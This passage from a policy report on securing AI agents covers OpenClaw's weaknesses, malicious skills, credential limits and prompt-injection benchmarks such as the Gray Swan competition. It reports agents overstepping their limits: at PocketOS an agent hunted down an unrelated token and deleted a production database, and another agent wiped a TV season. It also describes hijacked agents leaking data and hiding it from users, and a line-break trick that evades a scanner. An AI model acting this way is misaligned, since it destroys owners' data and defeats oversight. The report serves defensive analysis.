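Pirch and colleagues think many of the failures can be fixed with methods operating systems have used for decades. Providers could add sandboxes and limits on outgoing connections now. Keeping each tool's data out of the shared context would take more adaptation, and indirect prompt injection still has no reliable fix. Each of the four projects has adopted only some of the known protections, and the researchers argue that combining them would make agents safer without new research.

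The choice of language model also affected the results. When the researchers switched from Qwen3.5, the open-weight model used in the main tests, to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, successful attacks on OpenClaw fell from 16 to five, but those on IronClaw fell only from seven to six. The OpenClaw drop is partly due to the researchers not adapting the failed attacks to the new model. When IronClaw ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, a simple prompt injection overcame a refusal. A stronger model helps, but a deployer can swap the model at any time, while a sandbox limits the damage whichever model is running.

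### Malicious extensions

People extend OpenClaw with "skills", which are written instructions for a task, often bundled with programs that do part of the work. Online marketplaces offer more than a million of them. Fortune (2026) cites a report that attackers uploaded 14 fake skills to ClawHub, OpenClaw's own marketplace, within days. The skills posed as tools for trading cryptocurrency and infected the computers of people who installed them. According to Pirch and colleagues, the malware-scanning service VirusTotal documented hundreds of malicious skills in February 2026.

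A malicious skill is in some ways worse than a malicious email, because it can contain ordinary code that runs without any decision by the model. It can also replace a trusted tool with a compromised one, so the agent requests a harmless action and the machine does something else.

OpenClaw added a scanner for dangerous code in version 2026.2.6. The test version from the end of March also blocked an installation by default if the scanner reported a critical problem or failed to finish. The user may need the option "dangerously-force-unsafe-install" to install anyway. Blocking when the scan fails is sensible, because otherwise an attacker could get past the scanner by crashing it.

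Scanners still miss risky code. Pirch and colleagues found that OpenClaw's security audit detected one risky command, "eval", only when the opening bracket was on the same line, so an attacker could evade it by adding a line break. A safer default would limit what a skill can do once installed, as phones do with apps. A weather skill would have no access to email, and a skill that summarises documents could not connect to the internet unless the owner allowed it.

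### Settings a rule could name

An inspector could check for most of the weaknesses in OpenClaw and its rivals by examining the product itself, just as one could check cameras for shared passwords. The tests below start from a fresh installation, set up according to the provider's instructions with no other changes.

| Setting | Test | The product fails if |
|---|---|---|
| Network exposure | Scan the machine from another one on the same network, once for each installation route the provider offers | Any part of the agent answers |
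| Authentication | Connect without a secret, first directly and then through a reverse proxy on the same machine | The agent accepts a command or reveals data |
| Sandboxing | Request a file in the owner's home folder and a change to the agent's own code | Either request succeeds |
| Tool permissions | Request a message to a stranger and a connection to an unlisted website | Either happens without the owner's permission |
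| Storage of secrets | Save a dummy token, then copy the agent's data folder to another machine | The token is readable there |
| Third-party extensions | Install a harmless extension that contains known dangerous code or reaches for data it did not declare | It installs or gets the data without an explicit override |
| Updates | Install a version with a published serious flaw and wait for a set period | The software neither updates itself nor warns the owner |

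To test sandboxing and tool permissions, the tester could replace the language model with a short script that requests the forbidden action every time. The result would then depend only on the surrounding software and would be the same on every run. Pirch and colleagues similarly treat the model as completely untrusted. The scripted test can show what would happen if hidden instructions fooled the real model, but not how often they would.

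Going by its documentation, an ordinary OpenClaw installation should pass default-configuration rules on network exposure and authentication, but the Docker setup would fail on exposure. OpenClaw would also fail on sandboxing because, according to its README, tools in the owner's main session run directly on the host unless the owner configures a sandbox. It would probably fail on tool permissions too, since agents with the messaging tool can by default write to people in other conversations and on other services.

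It would also fail on storage, because the database in its data folder holds login tokens for outside services as plain text. The project advises owners to treat the folder and its backups as credentials. Encryption would protect the tokens in a stolen backup, provided the key was stored elsewhere. It would not stop an attacker who controls the running machine, because an agent that runs unattended must be able to decrypt its own tokens, and the attacker could do the same.

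The update test is the hardest to get right. Automatic updates would have fixed CVE-2026-25253 on thousands of machines, but they would deliver a malicious version just as quickly if an attacker took over the project's release process, as happened with LiteLLM. The University of Toronto advised its staff to turn off automatic downloads for software that updates through npm, the package service that distributes OpenClaw, and to review each package first. The test therefore accepts a warning instead of an update, although a warning is weaker protection for an owner who never looks at the control panel.

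A rule of this kind would also need to define what counts as an installation. If it covered only the main installer, a provider could comply and still publish a Docker setup that would fail the same test. The test should cover every installation method the provider documents.

### Why "ask every time" can fail

Many agents instead ask the user by default before each risky action. In theory, this keeps the user in control, and the provider doesn't have to decide in advance what is safe.

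The leading coding agents, which write and run software on a developer's machine, had different default settings in early 2026. Anthropic's Claude Code asked for the user's approval before it edited files or ran most commands, and its sandbox was off by default. OpenAI's Codex ran commands in a sandbox by default, which blocked internet access and limited changes to the project folder, and it asked for approval to go beyond those limits. Both had an option with "dangerously" in its name that turned the protections off.

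People who are repeatedly asked for permission get used to saying yes. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts. Most requests from a coding agent are legitimate, so that figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. But someone who approves nearly everything has little reason to read the next prompt closely, and the rare malicious one looks much like the rest. Pirch and colleagues call this approval fatigue and warn that malicious skills can exploit it, although they did not measure it.

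Even an attentive user can miss a malicious request if an attacker triggers enough of them. If the user spots each one nine times out of ten, the chance that at least one of n requests gets through is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is 10% for one request and about 65% for ten. This is a rough estimate because it assumes that the user is equally alert each time and learns nothing from the first suspicious request. Fatigue would raise the chance, while suspicion would lower it.

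Users may lack the information to judge a permission request. If a shop's support agent asks permission to "query customer table", the employee can't tell whether the query fetches one delivery date or every address. An agent that starts work when an email arrives at night has nobody to ask for permission.

A default protection can also be documented but do little in practice. The February code review lists human confirmation of tool use among OpenClaw's default protections. Yet in tests by Pirch and colleagues two months later, the agent read a file containing a hidden command and ran the command without asking. A regulator should therefore test whether the confirmation prompt appears rather than rely on the documentation.

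Permission prompts work better when they are rare. If a sandbox already blocks access to private files and unknown websites, the agent can do routine work inside it without asking, so a prompt signals that something unusual is happening. Pirch and colleagues recommend that permissions be specific, understandable and tied to behaviour the user can observe. A specific prompt, such as "Send the addresses of 4,000 customers to an outside email account?", gives the employee a real choice.

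### What happened with databases

Database software went through a similar change a decade earlier. MongoDB, a popular database, did not require a password by default. From 2014 its official Linux packages accepted connections only from the same machine by default, but other installation methods left it open to the network. In January 2017 attackers wiped tens of thousands of MongoDB databases that were reachable without a password and demanded payment for the data. Later that year, version 3.6 made local-only connections the default for every installation method. OpenClaw's Docker setup repeats MongoDB's earlier mistake of having a safe default for one installation method and an open one for another.

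Elasticsearch, a search database, had accepted only local connections by default since 2015, yet attackers wiped thousands of its servers in the same wave. Their owners had opened them to the network, often so that another machine could reach the data, and password protection was a paid extra at the time. Elasticsearch's developer made basic protection free in 2019 and turned it on by default in version 8.0, released in 2022.

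A fall in exposed databases after either change would not prove that the new defaults caused it, because attacks, publicity and the spread of managed cloud databases also changed owners' behaviour in the same years, and old versions stayed in use long after the new defaults arrived. The Elasticsearch attacks do show that a local-only default is not enough when the software has to work over a network. It is safer for the software to accept outside connections only once it has a password, as OpenClaw's gateway now does.

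### When users switch protections off

The main objection to rules on defaults is that users will change the settings. An agent is useful because it has access to things, and each protection blocks something that somebody wants. The OpenClaw exposures seem to support this, since the ordinary version accepted only local connections, yet tens of thousands of control panels were exposed to the internet. SecurityScorecard also tracks YouTube tutorials that teach insecure settings, which suggests that some users weaken their agents by following instructions they don't fully understand.

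But internet scans are a biased sample, because they find the owners who opened their installations and miss everyone who left the gateway on loopback. Nobody can work out from these counts what share of users changed the default without knowing how many people run OpenClaw in total.

Most of the exposed installations that Censys found still required a token. Their owners had made the agent reachable, or had used a Docker setup that did so, but had left authentication on. Nearly half of the exposed installations that Hunt.io found still used the default port. People seem to change only the setting that blocks what they want to do, which is a reason to regulate several defaults separately instead of relying on one.

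Data from coding agents point in the same direction. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that new users of Claude Code let it act without any approval prompts in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% among experienced users. The increase suggests that users become more likely to turn the prompts off as they gain experience. Even so, the prompts stayed on in most sessions. These users are mainly software developers, who are better able than most people to change a setting, so defaults probably matter more for a small business with no technical staff.

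Rules could also cover how the software handles overrides. OpenClaw puts "dangerously" in the names of many risky settings, and its audit command lists any insecure settings it finds turned on. A rule could require both measures, and could also require that turning off one protection leaves the others in place. For example, an owner who needs to reach the agent from a phone should be able to allow network access without losing the token or the sandbox.

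## Limits on the credentials an agent holds

Safe defaults help keep strangers out of an agent, but they don't limit what the agent can do in the systems it can access. An agent's production credential lets it into other systems, such as a shop's database, mail server and hosting account, whereas a camera's factory password lets an attacker into only the camera.

The device rule would do less for agents. Password bans work because a unique random password stops one known secret from opening thousands of cameras. Tokens for business services are usually already long, random and different for every customer, so most agents would pass a "unique per device" rule without any change. Passing wouldn't make them much safer, because an attacker who controls an agent doesn't need to guess its token. Limits on what the token allows and how long it lasts matter more for agents.

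### Deletions without an attacker

PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car rental businesses, lost its production database on 24 April 2026. Its founder, Crane, blames a coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was doing routine work in staging, a separate test environment, when it hit a credential mismatch. According to a report in the AI Incident Database (2026), it tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's host, and searched the code until it found a token in an unrelated file.

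PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains. Crane, quoted in The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets*, says Railway gave no warning that the token also allowed every other operation in its API, including deleting volumes. The deletion took one web request, which Abdelwahab reproduces in a post on Railway's blog, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The backups were in the same volume, so they were deleted too. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* reports that Railway later recovered the data.

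A token that worked only for domains would have prevented the deletion, and a delay before erasure would have made it reversible. Railway's dashboard kept deleted volumes for 48 hours, but its API erased them immediately. Railway's *Undoable deletes* (2026) announced the same 48-hour period for the API. Limiting the credentials PocketOS gave the agent would not have been enough, because the agent found the token on a developer's machine.

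In July, Antipov (2026) reported in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame") that an agent running Claude Opus 5 had mistaken a production database for the test one and destroyed it. The agent had unrestricted rights, and backups restored only part of the data. If the developer had given the agent a credential for the test database alone, the same mistake would have destroyed nothing important.

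In October, an AI agent with access to a television company's production server wiped a finished season, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*. Giving the agent read-only access to the finished edit would have prevented the deletion.

### Thefts by attackers

None of those three cases involved an attacker. In the Supabase demonstration described earlier, an attacker planted a customer message, and the agent read private records using a key that bypassed the database's row-level rules. Read-only access would not have prevented this. A key that obeyed the rules could have, if they had denied the agent access to those records.

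Attackers can also steal an agent's credentials without manipulating the model. In August 2025, attackers used tokens stolen from Drift, an AI chat agent sold by Salesloft, to copy records from hundreds of companies' Salesforce accounts. They then searched the records for more passwords and keys. Tokens with narrower permissions would have exposed fewer records, and shorter-lived ones might have ended the theft sooner, unless the attackers could renew them.

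Public records contain many more mistakes than attacks. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage with no attacker involved. Cyera sells security software for AI, so it has an interest in a high count. Mistakes are easier to notice, since a company soon discovers that its database is gone but may never learn that someone copied it. The two problems need partly different limits. A 48-hour delay gives a company time to reverse a deletion, but the company cannot recall customers' addresses once the agent has emailed them to a thief.

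### A separate identity for each agent

The easiest way to set up the shop's support agent is to give it an employee's login. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post by Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo, calls such sharing common and warns that it undermines accountability. If the agent exported the customer table at night, the export would appear in the database log under the employee's name. The shop also couldn't revoke the agent's access without locking the employee out. Running an agent on a laptop under its user's account causes the same confusion.

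NIST recommends giving each agent its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the person or system that operates it. Existing standards cover much of this. With SPIFFE, a company's infrastructure verifies a running program and issues it a short-lived cryptographic identity, so nobody has to put a password in the program's settings. With OAuth 2.0, a user approves limited access at the service itself, which gives the agent a token, so the agent doesn't need the user's password. Tobin South and colleagues extend OAuth with credentials that record whom an agent is acting for.

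The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) proposes tying an agent's identity to facts a computer can verify, such as the signature of its current code and model, and checking them at every critical operation. The company could then isolate an altered agent. These checks would not stop prompt injection, because an agent that follows instructions in a planted ticket still has the same code and model. A separate identity makes the theft traceable and the agent easy to switch off, but the company would have to narrow the agent's permissions to prevent the theft.

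Consumer agents are harder to identify. An online store has little control over the software its customers use, and may not be able to tell an agent from a person if the agent logs in with the customer's password. NIST expects people to keep sharing passwords with agents unless the secure method is also easy.

### Narrow and short-lived tokens

A token's scope is the list of things a service lets its holder do. The token at PocketOS needed a scope covering only domains. Many services offer only a few broad scopes, such as "read orders", which would still expose every customer's orders. Rich Authorization Requests, an extension to OAuth, allows more detailed requests, such as access to one order for one customer. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops identity standards, told NIST that people expect identity systems that are still maturing to provide fine-grained control over agents.

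Even a well-scoped token is dangerous if someone copies it. Most tokens are bearer tokens, which a service accepts from anyone who presents them, and people often leave them unprotected in settings files and logs. A short lifetime limits how long a copy is useful. Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession (DPoP) requires the agent to sign each request with a private key, so a thief who has only the token can't use it. In September 2026, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting tokens from theft and misuse.

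Token expiry gives much less protection against an agent that is already misbehaving. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, so even a five-minute token would have lasted long enough to carry it out. Expiry could still have prevented the deletion, because a token issued for the domain work might have expired before the agent found it.

### Keeping the secret away from the model

A credential broker is a separate program that holds the secret and uses it on the agent's behalf. For the shop's support agent, a lookup would work as follows:

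1. The model outputs a request for an order, without any token.
2. The runtime passes the request to the broker.
3. The broker checks the request against rules that the agent cannot change.
4. If the rules allow the request, the broker adds the token and queries the database.
5. The broker records the call and returns the order without the token.

Since the token never enters the model's context, a planted instruction can't make the model put the token in an email. The agent can still misuse any access the broker permits. If the broker's rules allow the agent to read the whole customer table, an attacker can get every address without seeing the token.

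*Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) presents a prototype of the checking step. For each tool call, the prototype identifies who is acting, what the action is and what it affects, then looks for a rule that permits the call. If no rule does, or if the check crashes or takes too long, it refuses the call. A permission can also carry a duty, such as telling the head of security after installing software. Decisions took under 10 milliseconds in preliminary tests on one machine, so speed is not a serious objection to checking every call. But the prototype only simulates credential verification.

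Companies can already buy credential brokers. Agent Security Index's *Agent identity & authorization* (2026) lists 16 identity and permission tools for agents, including one from Aembit that keeps credentials for other services out of the agent. Only two of the 16 are open source or have an open-source edition, so a rule requiring a broker could be expensive for volunteer projects unless free ones improve.

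### Read-only access and irreversible acts

Many tasks don't require an agent to change any data. A support agent that reports delivery dates only needs to read orders, and a read-only credential would prevent it from deleting them. The database has to enforce this restriction, because an instruction not to delete anything is only text in the model's context, and the model may not follow it.

Some agents do need to change data. Human confirmation makes most sense for irreversible actions, such as sending money or permanently deleting a database. Asking for confirmation of everything else leads to the approval fatigue described earlier, which NIST compares to attacks in which criminals keep sending login prompts to someone's phone until the person approves one.

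The confirmation should come from the service or the broker, not the agent, since a compromised agent could skip the question or describe the action misleadingly. A question from an agent can be risky even when it looks honest. The Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting agents to tools, lets software ask the user for information during a task. NIST warns that an agent could use this feature to obtain a password, and the protocol's specification advises against using it for sensitive information.

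Deletion delays avoid some of these problems because they don't rely on anyone reading a prompt. But the service must keep the deleted data somewhere the agent can't erase it, and PocketOS's backups weren't stored that way.

### What the limits change for the shop

Suppose the shop's database holds one record for each of its 40,000 customers and 120,000 orders. A standing credential for the whole database gives the agent access to all 160,000 records. If the agent can read, change and delete each one, the credential permits 160,000 × 3 = 480,000 combinations of record and action.

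Now suppose the customer has to log in before submitting a ticket, and the broker issues a new token for each ticket. The token lets the agent read that customer's record and orders, four records on average, for ten minutes.

| | Broad standing credential | Narrow expiring credential |
|---|---|---|
| Records within reach | 160,000 | 4 |
| Actions on each record | Read, change, delete | Read |
| Record-action combinations | 480,000 | 4 |
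| Useful to a thief for | As long as nobody revokes it | Up to 10 minutes |
| Possible email recipients | Anyone | The customer's address on file |

The database would now reject the query from the planted ticket asking for every customer's address, and the mail server would separately reject the outside recipient. At worst, the attacker would receive their own order history. Submitting 100 such tickets from the same account would return only the same four records each time.

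This works only if the broker takes the customer's identity from the login. If it accepts whatever customer number the model outputs, a planted ticket can make the agent request a narrow token for each customer in turn, until it has reached all 160,000 records.

The narrow credential also makes the agent less useful. For instance, it couldn't check whether other customers had reported the same broken kettle. The shop could give that job to a second agent that can read complaints with names and addresses removed but cannot send email.

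### NIST's work on agent identity

NIST is developing guidance that a future rule could draw on. Its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence began a project on agent identity and authorization with *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), a concept paper published in February. Its questions for companies included how agents differ from other software, what information an agent's identity should contain, and whether that identity should be permanent or last for one task. According to Forkast's *What is agent identity?* (2026), the paper's priorities are authentication that goes beyond API keys, least privilege, audit records and prompt injection.

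Fisher and Galluzzo drew on the responses for their August post. They mainly argue that agents are bringing back old mistakes, such as shared passwords, permanent keys and excessive permissions, and that companies can correct many of these with existing standards. They recommend separate identities, tightly scoped tokens that work only at the intended service, and sandboxes for agents that run on a user's own machine.

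On 27 October 2026, Booth (2026) published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* with Fisher, Galluzzo and Tom Clancy, moving the series on to design principles for the systems that companies use to manage agents' identities. The project also plans an online resource hub and formal NIST publications.

These are recommendations, not legal requirements. Forkast reports that no single standard for agent identity had been ratified by mid-2026, so a law that named one now might pick the wrong one. It would be safer for the law to specify the result, such as a token that stops working after an hour, and let providers choose the method.

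### A rule modelled on "unique per device"

For agents, the equivalent of a unique password would be a separate credential for each installation that gives only the access the task needs, for a limited time. A rule could require a provider's product, unless the deployer deliberately changes the settings, to:

1. use a separate identity for each installation and never ask for a person's password;
2. request access only to named resources, and read-only access unless the task requires more;
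3. use tokens that expire within an hour;
4. keep tokens out of the model's context and out of files that the agent's tools can read;
5. obtain approval outside the agent for any act that nobody can undo;
6. stop using a credential if the agent gains a tool that the deployer had not approved.

The one-hour limit is only illustrative. A nightly backup might need longer, and a payment should need much less.

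The last requirement deals with agents that change after someone has authorised them. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent with permission to diagnose a failed test. If the agent later adds a tool that connects to the internet, the old permission covers an agent that the user never evaluated. Zhang and Zhang propose that each permission list the changes after which it remains valid. The list could include routine model updates, which would avoid a new approval prompt every week.

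Zhang and Zhang also propose a fixed ceiling, B, on the effects the agent may have. At time t, a monitor outside the agent's control allows a set of effects Pₜ, which can shrink or grow but must stay within B. The monitor admits an action only if the effects it requests fall within Pₜ. If the action's real effects never exceed the requested ones, then

real effects ⊆ requested effects ⊆ Pₜ ⊆ B,

where ⊆ means "is contained in". Good performance can unlock more of what the user originally approved, but only the user can raise the ceiling. The proof assumes that the monitor sees every relevant action and correctly identifies what it could do. A malicious extension that secretly does more than its description suggests would break that assumption, so the monitor has to control the real connection to the database and not just read the tool's name.

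An inspector could test most of the rule without using anyone's live data. They would install the agent twice and connect both copies to a dummy shop with invented customers. The product would fail if the two copies used the same credential. The inspector would then replace the language model with a short script, as in the earlier tests of default settings, and use it to request a forbidden record, a permanent deletion and the token itself. They would also copy a token and try it after an hour, and add a new tool to see whether the old credential still worked.

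In another test, based on the PocketOS case, the inspector would leave a decoy token in an unrelated project file and have the script search for it. If the agent's tools could read and use the token, the product would fail.

The requirement to grant "only the access the task needs" is harder to check because people may disagree about what a task needs. The provider could publish the permissions each advertised task requires. The inspector would then remove them one at a time, and the provider would have to justify or drop any permission the task still worked without. This would work well for a support agent with five documented tasks but poorly for a general assistant such as OpenClaw, whose owner may ask it to do almost anything.

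### Who grants the access

A rule limiting an agent's credentials is difficult to apply mainly because the agent's provider usually doesn't grant the access. A camera's manufacturer sets the factory password, but a shop that uses an agent creates the credential for its own database and can give even a well-designed agent an administrator's key. Finland's Traficom accordingly tells organisations that deploy agents to secure the model, the prompts and the tools, and to match the agent's autonomy to the damage an error could cause.

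Well-intentioned deployers can also become less careful over time. Joshi and colleagues describe a pattern in financial services in which a firm starts with a cautious pilot, then gradually relaxes confirmation requirements and gives the agent more freedom. The firm ends up with a powerful agent that it still supervises as if it were a pilot, and nobody can say who authorised the change. US banking regulators left agents out of their April 2026 guidance on model risk management, but said each bank remained responsible for governing its agents.

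SC Media's *AI agents make identity the front line of enterprise security* (2026) says the next step for companies is to give every agent a human owner and grant access only when a task requires it. The brief draws on a conference held by SailPoint, which sells identity software, so it is better evidence of what vendors recommend than of what most deployers do. A small business is unlikely to have anyone whose job is to review an agent's permissions.

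A credential's limits also depend on the service that issues it. Railway issued the token only with full powers, so neither Cursor nor PocketOS could have narrowed it. After the deletion, Railway said it would reassess its token permissions. Its new connection for agents uses short-lived tokens and prompts the user to consent to specific access, according to daily.dev's summary of Abdelwahab's post.

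A workable rule would divide duties by what each party controls. The provider would make the agent request narrow access and warn the deployer when a credential allows far more than the task needs. The service would offer narrow tokens and delay permanent deletions. The deployer would choose the permissions, name someone responsible for them and withdraw them when the job ends.

Regulators would find the deployer's duties the hardest to enforce. They can test a provider's agent in a laboratory, and they can test a hosting company by opening an account, creating a token meant for managing domains and trying to delete an empty volume with it. But they would have to audit a shop to find out what credentials it has given its agent, and no regulator could audit every small business. Rules for deployers would probably have to rely on spot checks, conditions set by large customers, and liability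 after a breach.

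## What testing can show about resistance to hidden instructions

Limits on credentials reduce the damage a hijacked agent can do. Security tests can estimate how often hidden instructions hijack it. A shop comparing two support agents would want to know that rate, and a regulator might want to set a maximum. But the rate depends heavily on who wrote the attacks. In tests published in September 2026, a stronger attacker raised the success rate against one model from under 3% to over 90%. Inspecting how an agent is built can give firmer answers, but about fewer kinds of harm.

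### How a hijacking test works

A tester gives an agent an ordinary task and plants an instruction with a harmful goal in something the agent will read while doing it. The tester then uses a success criterion to determine whether the agent carried out the instruction. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that succeed.

For the shop's support agent, the task might be to answer a ticket about a late delivery. The tester would add a paragraph to the ticket telling the agent to email the customer table to an outside address. The shop would be simulated, and a program would check its outgoing mail. The attack would count as successful if the mail contained the table.

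AgentDojo, an open-source test suite from ETH Zurich, contains many such scenarios in four simulated settings: an office workspace, a travel service, a Slack chat and a bank. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, added more serious attack goals to it. These included running a program from an untrusted web address, sending all of a user's cloud files to a stranger, and sending personalised phishing emails to everyone the user was due to meet, according to CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*.

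Seemingly small choices in a test's design change its result. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark covering several model families, reported an attack success rate of 19.6% when a language model judged the records of its test runs and 15.4% when fixed rules were used. A human contest described in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) used a stricter criterion. An attack succeeded only if the agent finished both the user's task and the attacker's, so one that stole data but left the user's question unanswered would have counted as a failure.

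The choice of harmful goal also affects what a test shows. A model may refuse to steal passwords because it recognises theft, even though it has mistaken the attacker's text for its user's. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) therefore recommends including harmless goals, which separate resistance to hidden instructions from a general reluctance to do harm. This matters for the shop because a thief's request to forward an invoice looks like any other, so a reluctance to do harm may not stop the model from obeying it.

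An average can also hide the most dangerous results. CAISI tested attacks with five goals, which ranged from sending a stranger a harmless email to stealing and deleting the user's largest files and demanding a ransom. The attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average, but much more often for some goals than for others. Running a malicious program, which could let the attacker take over the user's computer, was among the easier goals. A rule that limited only the average would treat that attack and the harmless email as equally bad.

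### The Gray Swan competition

In late 2025 the security company Gray Swan held a public red-teaming competition with the UK AI Security Institute, CAISI and several AI companies. Red teaming means attacking a system, with permission, to find its weaknesses. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, competing for $40,000 in prizes. The models came from American and Chinese companies, and the organisers hid the models' names from the participants.

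In 18 of the competition's 41 scenarios, the agent used tools for work such as online retail, healthcare or finance. In 15 it wrote software, and in eight it operated a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. Each scenario began partway through a conversation, just before the agent read the attacker's text. In one, a user asked for a summary of urgent emails, and the attacker had to make the agent mark an email about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

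Most scenarios required the attack both to cause a harmful action and to stay hidden from the user. A program checked whether the agent had taken the action, and a language model scored the agent's final reply on criteria such as whether it concealed what had happened. The researchers included concealment because users tend to read only the final reply, not the long record of tool calls.

Every model failed at least some of the time. In total, 8,648 attacks succeeded, or about 3.2% of attempts. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest rate, 0.5%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest, 8.5%. These rates exclude four trial scenarios. Participants successfully attacked Gemini 2.5 Pro at least once in all of the other 37 scenarios, but Opus 4.5 in only 13. Agents using tools, the kind most like the shop's, were the easiest to hijack, with 4.82% of attacks succeeding. Coding agents were the hardest, at 2.51%.

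More capable models aren't reliably more resistant to hidden instructions. Dziemian and colleagues compared attack success rates with the models' scores on a test of advanced science and found only a weak relationship, which could have been due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar science scores, about 85%, but attacks succeeded nearly twice as often against Gemini. Resistance seems to depend more on how a company trains its models than on how capable they are.

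The headline rates understate how often agents took harmful actions, because an attack usually didn't count as successful if the agent's reply revealed it. A shop's customers still lose their privacy if an agent sends out their addresses and then discloses this in its reply. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, nearly double its official rate. For Opus 4.5, the published figures imply about 2%, or four times its official rate.

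In other ways the competition was easier than a real attack. Participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call the rates an upper bound on agents' vulnerability to single-turn attacks. That seems too strong, because better attackers might succeed more often. OpenAI later ran GPT-Red, a language model trained to attack other models, against GPT-5.1 in an internal copy of the competition. GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for the human participants.

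### Results for newer models

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists five rounds of Gray Swan's competition between the start of 2026 and August. In October the company relaunched it with $300,000 in prizes (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). Larger prizes make the results more informative, because a criminal who could empty a company's accounts would put in more effort than someone competing for part of $40,000.

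Gray Swan also keeps the attacks that work on several models and tries them on new ones. In September 2026 Anthropic published results from this benchmark, which had 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios, in its system card, or technical report, for Claude Fable 5.1. An attacker with one attempt succeeded 0.1% of the time against Fable 5.1, rising to 1.0% with 15 attempts. Against the best model from another company, Gemini 3.7 Flash, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 9.2% of the time, and for most of the others the rate was between 24% and 53%. Gray Swan ran the Claude models without their special protections against prompt injection, while the other companies' public services may have had some switched on.

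OpenAI's results also depend on how the attack is delivered. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that in an August 2026 update, GPT-5.6 Sol failed against about 0.05% of attacks that GPT-Red typed directly into the chat, but 3.77% of those hidden in tools and outside content. The second figure is the one that matters for an agent reading tickets. OpenAI says its later model, GPT-6 Astra, is significantly more robust.

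Scores on the Gray Swan benchmark have fallen quickly, but they are hard to compare over time. Anthropic reported at the release of Opus 5 that attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time, according to The Decoder. The September system card gives 4.8% for the same model. In the meantime, Anthropic had added 670 new attacks and nine new scenarios to its report and changed which safety filters were on during the test. A certificate that recorded only "passed at 2%" would have been out of date within months, even if nobody had changed the model.

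### What a low success rate means

A low rate for one attempt can become a high one over many, as with the permission prompts discussed earlier. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, all n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each attack has a 1% chance of success, independent of the others, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Someone who can submit 100 tickets to the shop for free would therefore probably succeed at least once, even though the agent resists 99% of attacks.

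The formula can be too pessimistic because real attempts are rarely independent. Gray Swan tested Opus 4.5 with very strong attacks, which succeeded 4.7% of the time on the first attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The formula predicts 38% for ten attempts and over 99% for 100. The actual rates were probably lower because some scenarios were much harder to attack than others. If an attack always works in one scenario out of 20 and never in the rest, its average success rate is 5%, and repeating the attack will not raise that rate. A company whose agent matches the weak scenario will have it hijacked at the first attempt, which the company could not have predicted from the average. A useful test report would therefore give the results for each scenario, and for many attempts as well as for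 one.

A perfect score has limits too. Suppose a tester makes 5,000 attempts and none succeeds. The true rate could still be above zero, because a rare weakness might not show up in 5,000 tries. To find the highest rate that fits the result at 95% confidence, one solves

(1 − p)⁵⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05,

which gives p ≈ 0.06%. Any higher rate would have produced at least one success more than 95% of the time. A quick approximation is to divide three by the number of tests.

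For an agent that reads 10,000 hostile items a day, a rate of 0.06% would mean six successful attacks a day. Few small shops would receive nearly that many hostile items, but even 100 a day could lead to a successful attack about every 17 days. To show with the same confidence that the busier agent would suffer no more than one successful attack a year on average, the tester would need about 11 million attempts, all of them unsuccessful.

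In Anthropic's tests of web browsing, none of the attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded in 110 scenarios with ten attempts each when the company's strongest protections were on. This is a good result, but it can't show that the problem has gone away. If the 1,100 attempts are treated as independent, the upper limit on the success rate is about 0.27%, or 27 successes among 10,000 hostile items.

Even this calculation can understate the risk, because many attempts may be versions of the same attack. In the Gray Swan competition, one participant wrote 63 nearly identical attacks that together worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. The organisers removed exact duplicates, but an attack with one word changed still counted as new. If 5,000 tests consist of 50 attacks with 100 small variations each, they mainly show how well the agent resists those 50 attacks. If only the 50 distinct attacks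 are counted, the upper limit rises from 0.06% to about 6%.

The same repetition can mislead companies that train their models to resist attacks. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports research in which training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack. A test report should therefore include the number of distinct kinds of attack it covered, because a large total is not enough by itself to show resistance.

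### Attackers who adapt

The more serious problem is that the 0.06% limit holds only if future attacks are drawn at random from the same mixture as the 5,000 failed attacks in the test. In practice, a criminal can try thousands of ideas, keep the one that works and use it again.

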